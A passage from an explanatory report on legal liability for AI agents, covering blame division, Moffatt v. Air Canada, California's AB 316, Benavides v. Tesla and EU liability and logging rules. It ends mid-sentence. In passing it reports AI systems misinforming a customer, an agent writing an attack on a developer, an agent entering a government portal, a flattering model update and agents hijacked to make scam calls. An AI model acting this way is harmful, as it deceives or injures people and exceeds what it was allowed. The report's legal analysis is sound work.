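The doctrine also still requires evidence, since the Law Commission of Ontario points out that it applies only once the claimant has proved wrongdoing by each defendant. Srinivasan (2026) argues that this is a serious obstacle when agents built by several companies hand work to one another. Without a record of the instructions and data passed at each handoff, a claimant may be unable to show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the fault. Srinivasan suggests that lawmakers could, among other options, presume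 that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it shows otherwise. The claimant would then know whom to sue, and the company best able to explain the handoffs would have a reason to keep records of them.

### Shared accountability as a remedy

Tibebu and Shemtaga's remedy is to let groups bear responsibility as well as individuals. In the refund loop, the supervisor and the agent could each bear 44% of the responsibility, and the pair would jointly bear the remaining 12%. They leave the details to a later paper but mention Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result.

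A member's Shapley value is the average difference it makes, over every order in which the members could join. In the earlier case, the intake agent copied the wrong date and the eligibility agent used an old policy, and either mistake alone was enough to release the $900. Correcting the first mistake changes nothing, whichever one it is, and correcting the second saves the full $900. Each mistake comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets $450 of the blame. This improves on looking for a single decisive error, which would have found none.

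*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proves that the Shapley value is the only method that meets three of the requirements it considers, including that the blame adds up to the whole loss, but the method fails two others. The theorem still applies to Shapley values if the shares go to individuals. An even split between the supervisor and the agent would give each 50%, more than the 44% that the second axiom allows. Shapley values work here only if we drop the limit on foresight or assign the remainder to the group.

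A 12% share for "the supervisor and the agent together" would mean little to the seller unless somebody answered for the pair. The obvious candidate is the marketplace, which employs the supervisor and operates the agent. Bovens's definition already allows an organisation to be the accountable actor, so holding the marketplace accountable doesn't need new mathematics.

Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest another way to avoid the impossibility, based on traditions such as Ubuntu ethics that treat responsibility as collective. They say it disappears if the first axiom requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. But the second axiom would have to change too, because it would still limit each loop member to 1 − Λ. Outsiders still couldn't take on the remaining responsibility, because another assumption gives no foresight to people with no causal effect.

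There seems to be no published criticism of the theorem. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) had already argued against this type of claim, saying that philosophers had been "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility can be missing in principle. The one follow-up, a 2026 preprint by Blanchette, accepts the theorem and reports having derived the same result independently. Blanchette sees the same problem in legal cases about criminal risk scores, discrimination by algorithms and medical AI, where courts must reach a decision although nobody can establish what caused the outcome. Blanchette proposes systems that refuse to grant authority where attribution isn't possible. At the marketplace, this could mean that the agent gets no access to sellers' money until a named person or company has agreed to answer for every refund the agent pays.

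## Moffatt v. Air Canada and California's AB 316: liability without a full trace

Blanchette's proposal requires someone to agree in advance to answer for an agent. Courts and tribunals can make a company pay without that agreement, and sometimes without finding out how its system works. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed. California's AB 316 has since barred defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy. The ruling and the law both count against the claim by Nian and colleagues that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, though less decisively than they first seem to.

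### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced rates for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. This was wrong. The airline's bereavement policy, which the chatbot linked to in its answer, excluded requests made after the trip.

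Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of $1,640.36 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars) and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still got no refund.

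Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Neither side used an outside lawyer, and the tribunal decided the case on written evidence alone. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that five things were more likely than not:

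- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because it was providing a service to a consumer.
- The statement was untrue or misleading. The screenshot contradicted the airline's own policy page.
- Air Canada had been careless in making it. The airline could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement. A customer had no way of knowing which part of the website was accurate.
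- Relying on it had caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

Rivers could decide all five without knowing how the chatbot produced its answer. Air Canada didn't say what kind of program the chatbot was, so it might have been a language model or a much simpler program that looked up answers an employee had written. Rivers needed to know only that an automated system on the airline's website had given a customer false information.

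### The argument that the chatbot answered for itself

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't say why. Rivers inferred that the airline was "in effect" claiming the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The argument as he reports it would also have excused the airline for wrong advice from an employee on the phone.

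Rivers rejected it in a few sentences. The chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

That reasoning is hard to fault for a chatbot on a company's own page, but it would be hard to apply to an agent that works elsewhere. MJ Rathbun had its own account on GitHub, and OpenAI's agent got into a government portal unconnected to OpenAI's website. Scott Shambaugh and Services Australia were also not customers who had relied on something an agent told them. A court might well hold somebody liable in cases like these, but it would need other grounds.

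Moffatt had claimed $880, but Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages because taxes and airport charges would have applied to the cheaper fares too. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The calculation contains two $10 errors, one in the total Moffatt paid and one in the cost of the outbound flight at the reduced fare, which together left the damages $20 too low. Readers can find these errors because the decision lists every fare, tax and charge, but nobody outside the airline can find the mistake in the chatbot.

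Missing documents hurt Air Canada twice. It relied on the terms of its contract with passengers but didn't provide them, so that defence failed. It also disputed Moffatt's claims without providing any evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers inferred that such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline, and accepted the figure of $380 each way that Moffatt had been quoting from a phone call with its staff. (Other courts and the EU have rules for cases where a company withholds much more important evidence.)

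### What AB 316 removes and what it leaves

Air Canada was free to make its argument, and another tribunal might have taken it more seriously. California's AB 316 rules out a similar argument in advance. It added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code from 1 January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

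In the refund example, this would cover the developer, the deployer and the marketplace. As introduced, Assembly Bill No. 316 (2025) covered only those who had "developed or used" the AI. Adding "modified" made it harder for a company that adapts someone else's model to say that the law doesn't apply to it. Unlike the reasoning in Moffatt, the rule doesn't depend on where the agent was working or whether the victim was a customer.

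The law defines AI as a system, with varying levels of autonomy, that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. The ten-line script that pays out on lost parcels probably doesn't count, because it applies a fixed rule and infers nothing. This shouldn't matter much, since a company would struggle to persuade a court that such a script had acted on its own.

*California eliminates the autonomous AI defense*, an article by lawyers on the legal news site Mondaq, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It also says that if computers make decisions but can't be accountable, accountability shifts to whoever built, modified or deployed them. AB 316 does less than that, because removing an excuse doesn't make anyone liable. The California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316* says that under existing law, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A seller who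 sues for negligence therefore still has to prove that the marketplace was careless.

The law also keeps every other defence. It specifically mentions evidence about causation and foreseeability, and the California Civil Code also lets a defendant present evidence that someone else was partly at fault. The bill as introduced had no such clause, and amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences remained. In the refund case, the marketplace could still argue that:

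- an employee had sent the $900 by hand, so the agent didn't cause the loss;
- the agent had never paid an expired claim in 10,000 test complaints, so nobody could have foreseen that it would;
- the deployer had switched to a different model without warning, so the deployer should bear part of the blame.

The second of these arguments differs little from the banned defence. A defendant can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but can still argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do. Matthias's argument about the adaptive lift depends on unpredictability, so a defendant could still use much of it. If there are harms that nobody could have foreseen, AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable for them.

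The two arguments differ mainly in the evidence they require. A company can blame an agent's autonomy without producing any documents, but it will struggle to convince a court that a mistake was unforeseeable without test results and a history of complaints. The marketplace might keep better records for that reason, although AB 316 doesn't require it to. Courts also don't usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the exact chain of events, so the marketplace would gain little by showing that nobody could have predicted this particular refund.

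### Proposals in Australia and the United States

The Australian parliamentary committee that had questioned OpenAI about the Medicare breach published its final report on 24 November 2026, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Recommendation 22, as Neely (2026) summarises it in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, is that the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent carries out a task for which that person or company would otherwise be responsible.

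This suggests a simple test of asking who would have answered for the task if no agent had been involved. The marketplace would have answered for the $900 refund, because a clerk who paid it would have been working for the marketplace. The test is less useful for dividing the loss between the marketplace and the companies that supplied the agent, because a clerk has no developer who could share the loss. It is also only a recommendation, which the government would have to turn into law.

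Neely, a consultant, concludes that a company is responsible for its own records, because the agent can never be the defendant. He wouldn't expect proper records for an agent that only drafts summaries or books meetings, but would for one that spends money, commits the business to something or advises a customer. By that standard, Air Canada should have had a record of what its chatbot told Moffatt. Neely also describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow, in which an agent could pay refunds of less than $25. An $18 refund went through, and a control outside the model stopped one for $40. A similar control would have prevented the $900 loss and recorded the attempt.

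Three members of the US Congress have proposed rules for the developers of the most advanced models. They published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. The outline's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

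Developer liability would give a victim someone to sue when the operator is unknown or has no money, since the developer of a leading model is usually a large company that is easy to find. But Shambaugh would still have had to find out which of MJ Rathbun's several models wrote the attack on him. If the operator ordered the attack, the developer could also say that it wasn't "unintended" and that the rule therefore didn't apply. A court would then need the operator's messages to decide whether the developer was liable.

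It may also be unfair to hold the developer in the refund case liable, since it didn't connect the model to sellers' accounts or decide how much the model could pay out. If the developer must compensate the seller anyway, the marketplace has less reason to set a payment cap. However, the UK parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to spot the risks. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. That could be the marketplace for a missing payment cap and the developer for a model that gives in to persistent buyers.

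A separate US proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* describes a policy brief from the ACM, an association of computing professionals. The brief finds that neither the White House's AI policy framework nor the guidance on agents from six national cybersecurity agencies fully resolves who should answer for agents.

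### Can a company be accountable for a system nobody can audit?

Moffatt's case fits Bovens's definition of accountability well. Air Canada had to justify its conduct to a tribunal, which judged that conduct and ordered the airline to pay. Air Canada lost partly because its justification was poor. Nobody examined the chatbot. If "auditability" means being able to reconstruct how a system reached its answer, the case is a counterexample to the claim that accountability requires auditability.

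People who put liability first can also argue that requiring a full trace would be harmful. A company could protect itself by keeping no records, and someone with an $880 claim would have to pay an expert far more than that to examine the software. Courts already decide cases about human mistakes without such a trace. If an Air Canada employee had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, nobody would have needed to know what the employee was thinking. A company that has to pay whatever the cause also has a good reason to look for the cause, and better access than any outsider.

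Nian and colleagues asked for evidence of what a system did and whether it broke a rule, not for a full explanation of the model's reasoning. Moffatt had some of that evidence. The screenshot showed what the chatbot had told a customer, the policy page showed that it was wrong, and Air Canada obviously owned the website. The screenshot had no protection against tampering, but this didn't matter once the airline had admitted the error. Without the screenshot, Moffatt would have had to rely on memory or on whatever Air Canada had kept. The case shows that a claimant can win with a record of a single answer, which is much less than the framework requires.

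Many victims won't have even a screenshot, because they had no reason to take one. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that people often don't know that an AI system is being used in a way that affects them. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI wrote to it. Even a person with excellent evidence of the harm can't hold the operator liable if nobody can identify the operator, as in Shambaugh's case.

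The seller is in a better position, but would need evidence from other people to win a negligence claim:

| What the seller must show | Useful evidence | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| The marketplace is the right defendant | Contract and account statement | The seller |
| The refund was wrong | Return policy and purchase date | The seller and the marketplace |
| The marketplace was careless | Test results, earlier complaints, approval records | The marketplace |
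| The carelessness led to the payment | A log of what the agent read and did | The marketplace and its suppliers |
| The loss was $900 | Account statement | The seller |

Strict liability would remove the third requirement and make the fourth much easier to meet, because the seller would only have to show that the agent's payment caused the loss. The seller could then win almost entirely with documents it already has. The amount of auditability needed for accountability therefore depends on the legal rule. Lawmakers can reduce it by requiring less proof about the company's conduct, but the victim still has to know that something happened and whom to sue.

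Payment also does not correct the fault. The tribunal had the power to order Air Canada to do or stop doing something, but Moffatt had asked for money, and it ordered only payment. Air Canada had said it would update the chatbot, but the right repair depended on the cause of the error, which never became known. Correcting the text would be enough if an employee had typed in the wrong policy, but if a language model had made the policy up, it might still give later customers other false information.

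The airline might also have given many other customers the same wrong answer. If 100 customers each paid $650.88 too much because of it, and only Moffatt complained, the airline would pay out $812.02 and keep about $64,000 from the other 99. A larger penalty might make the airline more careful, but to repay those customers it would have to search the chatbot's old conversations to identify them.

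## Benavides v. Tesla and EU law: when the maker holds the evidence

The people who sued Tesla over a fatal crash in Florida needed a file from the company itself, whereas Jake Moffatt already had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Tesla maintained that it had never received the file. The plaintiffs recovered a copy from the wrecked car, and in August 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. Under a new EU directive, by contrast, if a maker fails to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective unless the maker shows that it wasn't.

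### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo. He had switched on Autopilot, which combines cruise control with Autosteer, a feature that keeps the car in its lane. The cruise control would not go above 45 mph on that kind of road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it.

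According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian. It gave no warning of them and did not brake. It ran through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was seriously injured.

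Autopilot is a partly autonomous system, at Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale. The car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. McGee accepted that this was his job. He told the emergency operator "I wasn't looking", and he later agreed that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

Tesla had good reason to know that McGee supervised Autopilot poorly. In the three months he had owned the car, he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. The owner's manual warned that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let him use it on Card Sound Road. McGee was formally in charge but did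 little of the supervising, like the Cigna physicians who signed off claim denials in seconds.

### The file Tesla couldn't find

Within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed its video and sensor data into a "collision snapshot" file and sent it to Tesla, according to Electrek's (2025) reconstruction from the trial record. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, but the data stayed on its Autopilot computer.

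About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took that computer and the car's media unit to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and said the data was corrupted. The technician later said the Autopilot computer had stayed off throughout the visit. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla withdrew that statement after finding evidence that contradicted it.

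Angulo and the Benavides family began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. The data had been on Tesla's servers since the day of the crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains how Tesla said it had searched. Tesla's system lists each snapshot in an index under the ID of the car's Autopilot computer, then unpacks it and stores the contents under the ID of the trip. Tesla looked for both IDs, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot.

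In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two units from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla suggested powering up the Autopilot computer to see what was on it. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, objected because this could destroy the data. In October he opened a forensic copy of the computer's contents and within minutes found the crash data and a confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

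The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence and asked Judge Beth Bloom either to rule in their favour without a trial or to treat the car's defect as established. In April 2025 she refused both. Sanctions that severe require bad faith, and she found that Tesla had been negligent but not that it had withheld or destroyed anything on purpose. The plaintiffs also had the data by then, three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay their costs of recovering and analysing the data.

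Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. This is odd, because Tesla admitted that the data had been on its servers all along. Perhaps somebody removed the index entries but not the files. That would explain why the search failed, but it wouldn't show whether the person meant to hide anything.

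The car had recorded the crash in great detail, but the recording didn't help the plaintiffs while Tesla held the only readable copy. They were lucky that the police had kept a second copy. Greentheonly says he couldn't recover the data from a similar crash today because Tesla has tightened its controls.

### What the data showed

In the video that greentheonly made from the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet a second, so these detections came about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also said that other data, which Tesla handed over late, showed the radar picking up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact.

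Both sides used this evidence. The plaintiffs argued that the car had seen the danger and failed to warn the driver. Tesla's lawyer called the data "amazingly helpful" because it showed that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching. He had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, which gave him 11 seconds. The data established what the car had detected and when, but the jury still had to decide what the car should have done. Even the plaintiffs' accident expert had never firmly concluded that the automatic emergency brake should have triggered.

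### A third of the blame

Tesla asked the court to end the case before trial. Judge Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let the jury consider whether the design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) quotes her as writing that McGee's admission of unsafe driving didn't automatically make him solely responsible. He had also testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

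The plaintiffs alleged three design defects: Autopilot worked on roads it wasn't meant for, it didn't make drivers pay enough attention, and the emergency brake responded only to objects in the car's own lane. The jury found Tesla 33% to blame and McGee 67%. McGee was not a defendant, because he had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and the Benavides family's at about $59 million. Tesla had to pay a third of each, $23.1 million and $19.5 million, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla also had to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant.

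Tesla maintains that McGee alone caused the crash. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented it, since McGee was speeding with his foot on the accelerator. It also argued that the car's design met or exceeded industry standards, and warned that verdicts like this would lead manufacturers to abandon safety features for fear of being punished when drivers misuse them. California's AB 316 wouldn't affect this defence, because Tesla was blaming the driver and not the car's autonomy.

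The concern about safety features is reasonable, because a system that prevents many crashes will still be involved in some, and a manufacturer that offered no such system would never face a lawsuit over one. But Tesla could have reduced two of the three alleged defects without removing anything useful, if it had blocked Autopilot on roads its own manual excluded and imposed a longer lockout on a driver with 23 strikeouts. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed anyway, which is a better argument for Tesla than the one about innovation.

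Tesla also called the dispute over the data an irrelevant sideshow that had turned the jury against it. Someone familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect on the verdict. Nobody can measure that effect, but some of the evidence against Tesla, such as the fact that Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road, didn't depend on the missing file.

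In February 2026 Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged the court to throw out the verdict and reject any duty to fit features that aren't standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. That would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

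### When an EU court must presume a defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Its 1985 predecessor still covers earlier products. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law. The new directive counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

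Liability is strict, but the injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

A claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider trade secrets, which it can protect with confidentiality measures. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. (The plaintiffs in Florida had complained that Tesla produced data in an unusable format.)

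The court must also presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove, under these conditions:

| What the court presumes | Condition |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it was required to disclose |
| The product was defective | The claimant shows that it breaks mandatory safety requirements intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered |
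| The product was defective | The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances |
| The defect caused the damage | The product has been shown to be defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect |
| A defect, causation or both | Despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the point, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that it is likely |

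Any one of the first three conditions is enough for a presumption of defect. The claimant must meet both requirements in the last row, so a complicated product isn't enough on its own.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. The directive doesn't say how, but a carmaker might produce test results showing that its brakes worked, or evidence that the driver would have crashed anyway. The maker can also escape liability by proving one of several defences, such as that the scientific and technical knowledge available up to the time the product left its control could not have revealed the defect. This is much harder to prove than that the company itself hadn't noticed the defect, but it leaves some room for Matthias's argument about machines whose behaviour nobody could have predicted. Member states may remove this defence for some products.

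Presumptions like these have some precedent in Europe. In a 2015 case described by Mondaq, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. A court might reason the same way about a model version known to make a particular dangerous mistake.

### Updates after the sale

A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. This defence would be generous to software developers, who keep changing what they have sold. The directive removes it if the defect comes from something within the maker's control, whether that is software, including an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A maker that can supply updates counts as having control.

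If OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users had led to an injury, for example, OpenAI could not have relied on the model being safe at launch. The court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning in deciding whether it was defective. But releasing a better version later doesn't by itself make the old one defective.

A company that substantially modifies somebody else's product and then puts it on the market is liable as its manufacturer. This could apply to a deployer that turns a general model into a very different and riskier product. The deployer would have a defence if the defect lay in a part that its changes didn't affect.

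### The same crash under EU rules

Suppose the crash had happened in an EU country, in a car that went on sale in 2027.

| Question | Florida | Under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Must Tesla hand over the crash data? | Yes | Yes, once the claim is plausible |
| What if it fails to do so by mistake? | It pays the resulting costs | The court presumes a defect, which Tesla can rebut |
| Who must prove that the defect caused the crash? | The plaintiffs | The plaintiffs, unless the crash is typical of the defect |
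| Does the driver's fault reduce what Tesla owes the victims? | Yes, to 33% | No |
| Are there punitive damages? | $200 million | The directive provides none |

The directive's rule in the second row would have made the most difference to the dispute over the snapshot. Judge Bloom refused to treat the defect as established because Tesla had not acted in bad faith. The directive's presumption depends only on a failure to disclose, and the text doesn't mention intent. Under that rule, Tesla would have had a much stronger reason to search its servers properly in 2023.

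It's less clear that the presumption would have survived until the trial. The directive doesn't deal with evidence that turns up late, and a court might decide that Tesla's failure no longer mattered once the plaintiffs had the file. Tesla could also argue that data it couldn't find was not "at the defendant's disposal", though that argument would be weak for files on its own servers.

The presumption would have been hardest to use if the plaintiffs had never recovered the car's computer. To show that Tesla had failed to disclose the snapshot, they would have had to show that Tesla had it, and Tesla was saying that the car had never sent it. They could still have argued, under the last row of the table of presumptions, that the missing data made their case excessively difficult to prove. But they would have needed other evidence that a defect was likely, such as McGee's strikeouts and Tesla's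 failure to respond to them.

Causation would have been easier for the plaintiffs to prove under EU law. If they had shown that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, a crash caused by an inattentive driver would have been typical of that defect. Tesla would then have had to show that McGee would have crashed anyway. In Florida, the plaintiffs had to prove that he wouldn't have, despite their own experts' concessions.

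Under the directive, McGee's fault also would not have reduced the award, because a third party's contribution can't lower what the maker owes the injured person. Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million, and could then have tried to recover some of it from McGee under national law. The compensation would probably have been much smaller, though, because Tesla's motion describes it as purely for non-economic harm, which the directive covers only as far as national law allows. Even the full $129 million is well below the $243 million that Tesla owes in Florida.

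Under the directive, a European court would still have to decide whether Autopilot was defective. It would have to weigh the manual's warnings against the software's failure to enforce them, and ask how much inattention Tesla should have expected from drivers. The cars other companies were selling might affect the level of safety people are entitled to expect, but the lack of a better rival system would not be a complete defence. Tesla could also hardly claim that nobody could have discovered a weakness in its driver monitoring, because it had a record of McGee's 23 strikeouts.

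### Duties to keep logs

A right to evidence doesn't help if the evidence was never recorded, so the EU's AI Act, a separate law on the safety of AI systems, requires logging. Under Article 12, systems the Act classes as high-risk must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system after its release and while it is in use. Article 12 mostly leaves the exact fields to technical standards, so a log could comply and still lack something an auditor needs.

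Article 19 of the AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 requires the same of the "deployer", the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

Six months is short compared with the time a lawsuit takes. Neima Benavides, the victim's sister, sued Tesla almost two years after the crash, and the plaintiffs began asking for the snapshot four years after it. Under a six-month rule, Tesla could have deleted the snapshot in October 2019. The Product Liability Directive gives injured people three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. A company could therefore follow the minimum period in the AI Act and have no logs left when a timely claim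 arrives.

Developers run a greater risk if they don't log at all. According to the directive's preamble, a product that lacks a legally required logging function breaks mandatory safety requirements and is therefore presumed defective. This gives developers a financial reason to build logging into high-risk systems, though not necessarily to keep the logs longer.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for the listed uses as 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028.

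Most of the agents in the earlier cases would fall outside the high-risk class even then. The listed uses include recruitment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts. None of these covers Air Canada's chatbot, the marketplace's refund agent or MJ Rathbun's offer of code to matplotlib. The class depends on a system's purpose, regardless of how autonomous it is, so the marketplace would probably have to keep logs if it used the same agent to sort job applications. These three articles do not apply directly to Autopilot either, because the AI Act leaves cars largely to the EU's vehicle-safety rules.

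The Product Liability Directive wouldn't help the seller who lost $900 either. It compensates people only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and excludes property and data used for professional purposes. It therefore doesn't cover money that an agent sends to the wrong person, or Moffatt's overpriced ticket. Scott Shambaugh could claim only if the attack had caused medically recognised psychological harm.

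A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have come closer to covering the seller. The European Commission published it in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims, including claims for purely financial losses where national law allows them. Courts could have presumed a link between a company's carelessness and what its AI system did. But they could have ordered disclosure only for high-risk systems, so the seller might still not have seen the marketplace's logs. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The seller would have to rely on the marketplace's contract and on national law, which might not give access to the logs.

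## Proposals to give agents lasting identities and named owners

A right to see a company's logs doesn't help someone who doesn't know which company to ask. Scott Shambaugh couldn't find out who was running MJ Rathbun, and Services Australia probably couldn't have named OpenAI from its own records. Several research groups have therefore proposed identifiers for agents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare these to car number plates, which don't show passers-by the driver's name but let the authorities look it up in a registry.

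### What an identifier names

An identifier could name a model, an account or a single running agent. Millions of users share a model name like "GPT-4o", and an account name identifies only a customer, who may be running fifty agents at once. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each instance, which is roughly one user's chat session. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one.

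The proposed identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance. The refund agent's identifier might be "refundbot7:48213". Every instance of the system shares "refundbot7", which should change whenever the underlying model changes. Only the instance that handled the disputed complaint has the number 48213.

The deployer would issue the identifier and attach information to it. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests including the agent's system card, a database of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created it or were created by it. The owner's name is optional. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* treats "identity binding" as a separate step, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to the agent. The name can stay hidden from everyone except authorised parties.

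The links between agents would matter most when one agent creates others. In an example from *IDs for AI Systems*, a user's agent creates several sub-agents through different AI companies and has them make scam calls. The telephone service records each sub-agent's identifier with the call. The police follow the links back to the original agent, whose deployer identifies the user. Ordinary access tokens can't provide these links, because each token works for only one service. But the police might also have found the user by tracing network addresses, so the identifiers may only save them time.

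### How a website checks an identifier

A website that receives an identifier needs to know four things:

- Nobody changed it on the way. The encryption that websites already use takes care of this.
- The company named as its issuer really issued it. A digital signature can show this.
- It belongs to the agent that sent it. This is harder, because someone could copy a genuine identifier and attach it to another agent, like a stolen number plate. The issuer has to tie the identifier cryptographically to the agent's own messages.
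- The issuer is trustworthy. No signature can show this.

The attached information can still be wrong. *IDs for AI Systems* points out that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating its system card. A certificate can even be a bad sign. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it didn't.

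### One permission, from an employee to a second agent

An identifier shows which agent is asking for a payment, but not whether anyone allowed it to pay. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding a signed permission, using the technology behind "Log in with Google" buttons. At the marketplace, it could work like this:

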